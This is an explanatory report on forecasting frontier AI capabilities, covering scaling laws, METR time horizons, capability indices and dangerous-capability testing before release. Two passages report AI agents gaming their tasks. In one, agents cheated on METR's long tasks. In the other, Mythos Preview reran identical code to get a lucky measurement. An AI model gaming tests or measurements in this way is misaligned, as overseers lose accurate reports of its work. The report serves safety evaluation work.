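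This is a rare published case of a developer forecasting a frontier model's task score. The forecast covered ordinary programming rather than a dangerous capability, and only a subset of the problems. The formula uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined when that rate is zero, so it offers little help with a problem that the small models never solve in any feasible number of attempts.

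A widely used alternative has two stages. The developer first fits a curve from compute to a loss, usually the loss on the correct answers to the test. It then fits a second, S-shaped curve from that loss, L, to the score:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the range above it, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. For questions with four possible answers, b is 0.25 and a is at most 0.75. An error in the first stage carries over into the second and can grow there. If a is 0.75 and k is 10, an error of 0.04 in the loss near the midpoint moves the predicted score by about 7.5 percentage points.

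Meta used this approach to forecast Llama 3's multiple-choice scores, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They proposed to skip the intermediate loss and fit accuracy, Q, directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

The formula has the same shape as the scaling law for loss, but without a floor, because it assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. For multiple-choice tests, scores are first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. For example, if a model's rescaled score is 30% and α is 0.2, the formula predicts a rescaled score of 44% with 6.7 times the compute.

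Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights. They fitted curves to the smaller runs and used them to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct law had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. The two-stage curves often fitted the smaller runs better but predicted the larger ones less accurately.

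The direct law was less accurate on harder tests. Its average relative error was 4.7% across all twelve benchmarks, but 9.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 13.4% on LBPP, a programming benchmark. When fitting the law, Krajewski and colleagues also excluded any run that scored less than 5 percentage points above guessing, because such scores were too noisy. Their method can therefore predict how scores will continue to rise, but not when they will start rising.

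The researchers' largest run used less than a hundredth of the compute of Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, and they tested no dangerous capabilities. They kept the training recipe fixed and didn't study post-training. When they changed the training data to a general web collection, the models' scores on code and mathematics fell to chance level.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), an earlier survey by Lourie and other researchers, was much more pessimistic. It found that most tasks had no predictable scaling law, even with the same training and validation data. Some scores fall before they rise, some jump, and some show no trend. A law that holds in one experimental setup may also fail in another. The results differ partly because Krajewski and colleagues trained a consistent series of models and forecast a short distance ahead, while the survey relied on existing checkpoints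 from other projects. Both results are consistent with the survey's advice that developers verify a law for their own task and setup before relying on it.

### Finding signals before the score rises

When every small model fails a task, a developer needs another sign of progress. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, run an expert's worked solution through a model and record how well the model predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps when given the steps before them. The researchers calculate 80 measures from these predictions, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices, with extra weight on some tokens.

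They tested the method on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Using only checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps, they forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when forecasting from general loss and 5.5 when forecasting from compute. The advantage varied across benchmarks, and on one the method's error was 6.9 points while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right.

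On harder problems in mathematics, science and programming, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the measures but not the final scores, over a roughly fourfold increase in pretraining compute and a nearly twofold increase in post-training compute. No single measure worked best everywhere. Patel and colleagues made their forecasts within one model's training and didn't test whether the same curves hold from small models to large ones.

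They didn't test agents or dangerous capabilities either. A security team could apply the same method by writing expert solutions to hacking exercises, so the method is one of the more promising ways to predict abilities that small models lack. Nobody knows yet how large the errors would be.

A second approach uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula. Hu and colleagues trained a small one, called NeuNeu, to forecast other models' scores. They used data from 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion weights, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. NeuNeu takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities that the model gives to individual tokens of a sample text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

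NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that map loss to score. The curves had an advantage because Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss. Most of the improvement came from the flexible predictor and the record of earlier scores, and about a tenth came from the token probabilities. NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so a developer can judge roughly how far to trust them.

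Hu and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 12 billion weights, much larger than those in its training data but far smaller than frontier models. All the tasks involved classification, and none measured a dangerous capability. The method also can't help a developer decide whether to start a run, but in a ten-week run it would give its first forecast after two weeks, when the developer could still stop or change the run.

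| Method | Largest model tested | Basis of the forecast | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to loss to score (Krajewski and colleagues) | 17 billion weights | Runs with up to 6.7 times less compute | 4.4 to 4.7 |
| Compute to score (Krajewski and colleagues) | 17 billion weights | Runs with up to 6.7 times less compute | 1.5 |
| Predictions of expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | 7 billion weights | First eighteenth of the same run | 2.4 |
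| Learned predictor (Hu and colleagues) | 12 billion weights | First fifth of the same run | 2.0 |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because the others come from different tests and models. An average error of 2 points may also include rare large misses, which matter more to a safety team than the average.

### Forecasting the moment of the jump

A developer can also try to predict when an ability will appear, rather than what a model will score. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), by Charlie Snell and colleagues, describes an early method that uses fine-tuning to make an ability appear in weaker models. On GSM8K, weaker models that failed with prompting alone could succeed after fine-tuning on similar problems. The number of fine-tuning examples affected how capable a model had to be before the ability appeared. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to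 this relationship and extrapolated it to estimate how capable a model must be to succeed with only a few examples in its prompt.

The method was presented as a way to predict the next generation of models from the current one, but the GSM8K experiment did not involve a dangerous capability or a frontier model. In principle, a developer could fine-tune its weaker models on cyberattack exercises and see how soon they start to succeed. It would need enough suitable examples and would be deliberately creating small models with the ability it was worried about. The results would be useful even without extrapolating to the next generation, because anyone who can fine-tune a released model could attempt the same thing.

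Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tries to predict when a model will develop one ability, induction, within a single training run. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, a model capable of induction predicts B. Before a model can do this, it normally develops an attention head that attends to the preceding token. Howe uses the appearance of that head as an early warning.

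In 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed, the early sign predicted the order in which induction appeared almost perfectly. The typical warning came 975 steps in advance, about 15% of the training time. A warning based on the training loss predicted the order equally well but came only 50 steps ahead, when the jump was practically under way. Howe then tested the rule, without changing it, on ten runs in each of two new settings. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs in the first setting and nine of the ten in the second.

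The interval between the sign and the ability didn't stay fixed under every change of training recipe. Halving the learning rate more than doubled it. A proportional rule worked better. Induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the sign appeared, so a sign at step 5,000 would give a forecast of step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. This rule passed a further blind test on five runs.

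Howe also checked for false alarms by training models that couldn't acquire induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The simple rule raised no false alarms at first. But in a new artificial language where looking back at the preceding token was useful for another reason, it raised a false alarm in all ten runs where the model couldn't acquire induction. Requiring early progress in the model's behaviour as well removed these false alarms.

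The evidence concerns one harmless ability, mostly in tiny models, and Howe lists what a frontier developer would still need. Researchers know the precursor of induction but not of most abilities of concern. A frontier developer also has only one full-size run and no matching runs in which the ability is blocked, so it can't measure how often a warning would be false. It would have to recalibrate the rule after any change to the training recipe that altered the pace of learning. To predict exploit writing, a developer would first have to find an internal change that reliably comes before the ability, because Howe's procedure can only test a candidate it is given.

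## Forecasting from the record of past models

A forecast from small runs requires access to a developer's training recipe and applies only to that recipe. Forecasters can instead extrapolate the published scores of existing models over time or training compute. This requires no training runs, and it accounts for improvements in data, post-training and tools as well as added compute, because the scores already reflect them. However, it assumes that the industry as a whole will keep improving at its recent pace.

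### Extending a trend in six ways

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six versions of the method in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They wanted to forecast the best score any model would have at a given date, because the strongest models are the most likely to bring new risks. So they fitted the trend only to frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten.

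Two of the six methods go straight from an input, x, to the benchmark score. The input is either the model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute, and the curve is S-shaped:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ax + b)))

The other four methods have two steps, like Meta's forecast for Llama 3, but with a measure of general capability, z, in place of the loss. The S-shaped curve runs from z to the score, and a straight line predicts z from the input:

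z = cx + d

One choice for z is the first principal component, PC-1. To calculate it, the researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. In earlier research, this single number accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. The other choice is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people pick the better of two models' answers. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 400-point lead should win ten out of eleven comparisons. Elo ratings have no maximum, whereas PC-1 stops being useful once models score near 100% on all its benchmarks. But an Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

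Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 existing models and six question-and-answer benchmarks. They sorted the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the groups before it. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points, with large misses counting for more.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
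|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step comparisons, which may be because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But few models were on the frontier, and some of the forecasts reached only two months ahead, so the errors are weak evidence of how well the methods work over a year or more.

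The researchers chose release date and Elo for their real forecasts because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models, while almost every public model has an Elo rating.

### How the forecasts turned out

The forecasts, made in February 2025, covered three benchmarks for agents. SWE-bench Verified contains real software problems to fix, Cybench contains hacking exercises, and RE-Bench contains research engineering tasks on which a score of 1 matches human experts. Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low elicitation, using a simple set-up with a command line and a file editor, and for high elicitation, using the best published set-ups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple set-up and 62% in the best public one.

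| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | Forecast for January 2026, high elicitation | Expected date of a very high score | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

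The dates for the first two benchmarks assume high elicitation, and the date for RE-Bench assumes low elicitation.

Half a year later, the software forecast was on track. In the two-step method, the logarithm of the odds of success rises linearly over time. Extending that line back from 87% in January 2026 and 90% in March gives roughly 76% to 79% for early August 2025. The best score when GPT-5 came out that month was about 75%, according to a comment by Aaron Staley on the LessWrong page *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, had forecast 85% by the end of the month.

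The hacking forecast was too slow. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts. That was eight months before the expected date for 90%, and at the edge of the 95% interval. A likely cause, which Pimpale and colleagues had already noted, is that few people had worked on getting the best out of models on Cybench, so the past scores, and the curve fitted to them, understated what the models could do. Almost all the models in the data also came from before developers trained models to reason at length. Past scores would likewise understate any dangerous capability that few people have tried hard to elicit, so a safety team should expect forecasts based on them to be too slow.

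### One scale for models and benchmarks

A trend on a single benchmark ends when models reach the maximum score. Cybench, for example, can't show whether the next model is better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Researchers get around this by combining many benchmarks into one index, so that harder tests still measure progress after models reach the maximum score on easier ones.

Anthropic's index, which supplied the capability scores in the earlier comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different tests. In a standard version, a model with capability θ has this expected score on a benchmark with difficulty D and steepness s:

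score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Software searches for the values of θ, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

In an invented example, two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150, and both have a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. Another model takes only the second benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability must be 150. The method can therefore place both models on one scale even though they didn't take all the same benchmarks. Anthropic used about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

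The example also shows why the index is less precise for the most capable models. A model with a capability of 180 would score 99.3% on the easier test and 95.3% on the harder one, while one with a capability of 190 would score 99.8% and 98.2%. A few badly written questions could hide the difference. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, so the model's score had wide error bars.

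### Testing for a break in the trend

Anthropic introduced the index with Mythos Preview to find out whether its models were improving faster than before. For each model that beat the company's previous best, it plots capability against time. It then picks one of these models as a breakpoint and fits two straight lines that meet there, one for the earlier models and one for the later ones. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress hasn't changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled.

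When the last model is unusually strong, the choice of breakpoint greatly affects the ratio of the later trend to the early one. For example, five models released at months 0, 6, 12, 18 and 21 might score 100, 104, 108, 112 and 120. The early trend is 8 points a year. With the breakpoint at the fourth model, the later line rises 8 points in three months, or 32 points a year, and the ratio is 4. With the breakpoint at the third model, a line from there to the last model rises 12 points in nine months, or 16 points a year, and the ratio is 2.

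For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. It also repeated the calculation as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model seems like a break when it first appears. Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upwards but didn't know whether the faster pace would continue. It worried most about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable choice could make the model look stronger or weaker. The link between internal and public scores also relied on the few tests and models that the two sets had in common.

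Anthropic uses the ratio mainly to rule out that its threshold for automated AI research has been reached, since AI can't have doubled the pace of progress if the pace hasn't changed. A high ratio can have other causes. In April, Anthropic attributed the bend to particular advances by human researchers, whom it had interviewed, but it didn't publish the details. It also argued that the ratio couldn't measure how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its successors, because whatever sped up the work on Mythos Preview happened before the model existed.

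METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study, and less in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

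The new estimate has some of the old weaknesses. The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how reliable the 80% figure is.

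Much of the case for a lasting change depends on unreleased models. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace. Several later internal models made that conclusion hard to defend. A forecaster outside the company therefore sees the trend late, and the delay is most misleading just after the trend changes.

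In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst doubts that the faster pace will last. Popst suggests that developers are expanding methods that are expensive to scale but started from a very low level, and progress would slow again once developers had expanded them as far as budgets allow. Epoch AI's index had already sped up in 2024, when the rate of improvement nearly doubled, and Popst argues that AI coding tools couldn't yet have helped researchers much. It is therefore quite possible for an index to accelerate without much help from AI. This objection is weaker against METR's result, because METR compared the recent pace with a period that began in March 2024, so its baseline probably already includes most of the earlier speed-up.

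### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizon is the best-known trend of this kind, and it has an advantage over an index in that its unit means something to an ordinary reader. METR has skilled professionals complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has AI agents try each task six times. If t is the human time for a task, the probability that an agent succeeds follows a falling curve, which one can write as

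probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks much faster than a person would.

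*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the main points on the chart. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes, and o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 40 minutes. GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, which means it doubled every 4.7 months. Growth was slower in METR's original data, where the horizon doubled around every 7 months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026).

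The horizon is much shorter if a user needs the agent to be reliable. In May 2026, METR put the public frontier at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). This gap implies a β of about 0.67 in the formula. On the same curve, the agent has a one-in-five chance of completing a task that would take a person 96 hours. Those odds may be good enough for an attacker who can try many targets, but they are too low for a company that wants to hand over routine work.

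The latest measurements on this task set are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had few failures from which to set an upper limit. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Agents also cheated on these long tasks, and after a review METR judged at least 16% of their apparent successes illegitimate. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

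The even spacing of the doublings may be misleading too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For models, 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard as 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and o1 reflects this small difference in difficulty among shorter tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, which makes the more recent part of the trend a better guide, at least for tasks of the lengths that METR has tested.

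### From tidy tasks to real ones

A bigger dispute is whether the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based its human times on a small and unrepresentative group of people and that the tasks are contrived. A program scores each task, mistakes rarely have lasting consequences, and the agent doesn't have to deal with anyone else. METR acknowledges these differences from real work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

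OpenAI's internal figures support the criticism. According to its *Research acceleration* report, the estimated success rate of its agents on real research tasks rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that completes slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for a public model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

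The success rates still at least doubled in seven months, so the trend in real work is also steep, though it starts from a lower level. How much to correct a forecast of dangerous capabilities depends on the danger. Much of cyberattack resembles METR's tasks, because an exploit either works or doesn't and the attacker can check immediately. Before April 2025, no model could complete the hardest hacking exercises of the UK government's AI Security Institute. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Research requires more judgement about what is worth trying, so METR's tidy tasks are a poorer guide to how well models will do it.

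In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities most relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

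### The record of the forecasters

People who know these trends well have recently tended to expect too little. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The best measured model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by year-end. She allowed for a possible speed-up and forecast 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March, with ten months left in the year, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast was much too conservative.

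Even so, Opus 4.6 didn't clearly depart from the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that it was slightly above the trend line for 50% success, but well within the margin of error, and on or slightly below the line for 80%. Cotra's forecast also shows that a measure can stop working before the date a forecast is for. METR couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours on its task set, so nobody could have used that set to tell whether a model had reached 24 hours.

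Some forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were too low. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team didn't expect a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. METR then estimated a factor of about two. Other forecasts of AI progress were too high. *AI 2027* overestimated SWE-bench scores for 2025, and its faster curve put the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, at four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August.

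Anthropic's warnings got stronger as the evidence arrived. In April 2026 it judged that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold for automated research, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Staff said the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold. By October, staff with access to the best internal model reported a gain of about 12-fold, and METR estimated that the overall pace had almost doubled. The two surveys were informal and may not be comparable, but Anthropic probably overestimated the productivity gain needed to double the pace.

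In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic had already met it. The company's warning thus came at about the same time as the capability, or slightly after. A warning in April would have had to rely on a single bend in the trend, which Anthropic could reasonably attribute to something else.

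### How much notice a trend gives

METR's uncertainty interval for the time horizon of the public frontier in May 2026 ran from 5 to 61 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or between 14 and 25 months of progress at one doubling every four to seven months. A developer can learn from such a trend that its models will probably be able to do a week's work on some kind of task within a year or two, and start building safeguards and harder tests now, but it can't learn whether the next model will get there. Opus 4.6, for example, came out only two and a half months after its predecessor and had more than twice the measured horizon.

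A break in the trend gives developers even less warning, and the slope ratio can detect a break only after a model exists and can be scored. Early results during training had already given Anthropic strong evidence that Mythos Preview would be very capable before the company calculated any ratio.

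## Testing a model during training and before release

By testing a model, starting with the checkpoints saved during training, a developer can find abilities that no scaling law or trend predicted. Tests can still miss an ability if nobody thought to check for it or if the testers failed to get the model to perform at its best.

### How the tests work

To check whether Claude Mythos Preview could help with biological weapons, for example, Anthropic ran automated tests on several checkpoints and on a helpful-only version, which was not trained to refuse requests. It gave the model tools and let it reason at length. When the model failed, staff studied why and wrote better prompts. For each test, Anthropic reported the highest score of any version.

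A later checkpoint can still have a skill even if it scores lower than an earlier one, because the drop may be due to chance or to further training changing how the model responds. Taking the highest score across checkpoints allows for this. That score may be partly due to chance, so the method tends to overestimate the model's ability, which is the safer error for a company that wants to show the model lacks a skill.

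Automated tests are quick enough to repeat on many checkpoints, but it's hard to tell from them how much the model would help a real person. Developers therefore add two slower methods. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how good that help is. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without, and researchers compare their work. Anthropic used both methods on a single helpful-only checkpoint from earlier in training, and relied on the automated scores to show that the finished model was about as capable as that checkpoint.

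| Test of Mythos Preview | Result Anthropic would consider notable | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 |
| Expert red-teaming, help rated from 0 to 4 | median of 2 (known weapons); a third of experts giving 4 (new weapons) | median of 2; nobody gave 4 |
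| Uplift trial, critical errors out of 18 | fewer than 1.8 | 4.3 |

More than a dozen specialists took part in the red-teaming. The median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. A 4 would mean insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two of the biologists gave a 3. The specialists found the model very good at combining research from different fields but poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. Several thought it was most helpful in the fields users knew least about, but one warned that people may fail to notice its mistakes outside their own field.

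In the uplift trial, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a laboratory procedure for a difficult virus that other scientists had already described in print. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and ten people using the previous model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. An earlier group using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, better than the Opus 4.6 group, perhaps because its members could spread their 16 hours over four days rather than three. Given this and the small groups, a difference of one error between groups is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

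In the trial, even trained biologists who used Mythos Preview couldn't write a complete procedure. Someone who saw only the model's automated scores might conclude that it could replace a virologist. A developer that could run only the automated tests would therefore have to treat the model as more dangerous than it probably was.

The slow methods also produce results late. Staff often start using a model before outside experts have finished testing it, and Anthropic's reviews before internal use, which took 24 hours for Mythos Preview, now rely mostly on evidence from older checkpoints, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

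### How early an alarm has to sound

A model can cross a capability threshold between two tests. Developers allow for this by setting an alarm at a lower score, which leaves them time to prepare safeguards. The alarm works only if the model's ability grows less between two tests than the distance from the alarm to the threshold:

largest gain between tests < threshold − alarm

In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 70 and the alarm is 50, so the margin is 20. A model scores 30 on its first test and 45 on its second, which is still below the alarm, so training continues. If the model gains another 15 points by the third test, it scores 60, and the developer can act while the model is still 10 points below the threshold. But if it gains 30 points, it scores 75, and the developer learns from a single test that the model has passed both the alarm and the threshold and that safeguards should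 already have been in place.

To guard against jumps of 30 points, the developer would have to set the alarm at 40. The model would then have triggered it at 45, and if progress had continued at the slower pace, the developer would have interrupted its work one test earlier than necessary. Testing twice as often also helps when an ability grows steadily, because it splits a gain of 30 points into two of about 15. It may not help if the whole gain comes within a short stretch of training, as when small models suddenly learn to continue a repeated sequence.

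Early safety frameworks fixed the interval between tests in advance. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, aimed for testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a measure that combines model size, data, compute and better algorithms. Google DeepMind wanted to use tests as alarms, so it sought ones it was confident a model would pass while still at least one such interval away from the threshold.

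Testing a model only after each sixfold increase in training compute leaves long gaps late in a run. If a run lasts 12 weeks at constant speed and the developer tests the model after two weeks, the next test is due at the end of the run, and five-sixths of the compute is used between the two tests. This interval suits abilities that grow with the logarithm of compute, as many benchmark scores roughly do, but it offers no protection against a sudden jump.

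According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company does a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first external release, and again if a later version has improved enough to undermine the original safety argument. It checks for such improvements when a post-training run ends. If models improve faster than the margin allows for, the company may test more often or change the level that triggers the alarm. It may also change that level after a model has set off the alarm, if it judges that the model is still far from the threshold. This is reasonable when the alarm was too sensitive, but the company would be judging a model it has already paid for and wants to release.

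Warning of a dangerous capability also requires a test that measures partial progress. Google DeepMind (2024) mentions research on measuring how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. ExploitBench, a cyberattack benchmark, does something similar with 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. It divides the work of exploiting them into 16 separately scored abilities, arranged in five levels. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested could trigger the flaws. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to make any progress on the next stage, building working parts of an attack inside V8's protective barrier. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases, and Opus 4.6 in none.

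If Anthropic had used only the last level of ExploitBench as its warning threshold, Opus 4.6 would not have reached it. The middle levels would have given some warning, but ExploitBench came out after Mythos Preview. On ExploitGym, another new benchmark, which tests models on 898 software flaws, Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times and Mythos Preview 157 times. An increase of that size between two successive models would exceed most safety margins.

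### Ruling a danger out or in

A test can rule out a danger if the dangerous ability requires the skill being tested. For example, a model that can't speed up a short piece of chip code can't replace a team of AI researchers. Passing the test doesn't show that the model can replace them, because research also takes judgement and planning. To show that a model has the dangerous ability, a developer needs a test about as hard as the dangerous task itself. Passing that test is strong evidence of the ability, but a model that fails may have come close to passing.

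Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. Models with the ability pass an easy test 95% of the time, and models without it pass 40% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 37%. If models without the ability also pass 95% of the time a year later, the test becomes useless, because the chance stays at 20% whether the model passes or fails.

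Testers call a test saturated when it no longer distinguishes between models. A model can pass every test whose failure would have ruled out a dangerous capability, even though nobody has a test that could confirm the capability. OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed its threshold for known biological weapons, so it applied the filters and access controls that the threshold would have called for.

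This is a sensible way to treat uncertainty when the safeguards are affordable. It is harder when the right response would be to stop using the model, because the company then has a strong reason to want a definite answer, which its tests can't provide.

### When models outgrow the tests

Automated AI research is the clearest case of saturation. Anthropic used to rule out this ability by testing models on a set of research tasks, such as speeding up code or training a small language model. Some scores were matched to the time a human would need to reach them. On the code task, a 200-fold speed-up corresponds to eight hours of an expert's work and a 300-fold speed-up to 40 hours. Mythos Preview passed the eight-hour mark on every task and sped up the code about 399-fold, well above the 40-hour mark. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that a model was below the threshold.

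In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic said it hoped to develop new methods as the old ones saturated. But in April it still had to rely on trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on staff reports, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable.

Anthropic asked 18 staff members about Mythos Preview, and one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, one positive answer would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all staff holding that view. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with respondents to clarify it would have reduced the number of positive answers, as it had with the previous model, but did not do so this time. The decisive evidence was a senior official's judgement, based on watching people work with the model and talking to them.

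To support that judgement, Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial and its user kept finding errors, including an invented programming function that the user found only after asking for a triple check. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments after it finished optimising a program, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. A good researcher wouldn't make these mistakes, so the examples show that the model couldn't yet be left to work alone. They are weaker evidence about acceleration, because a model that makes such mistakes can still greatly speed up the people who check its work.

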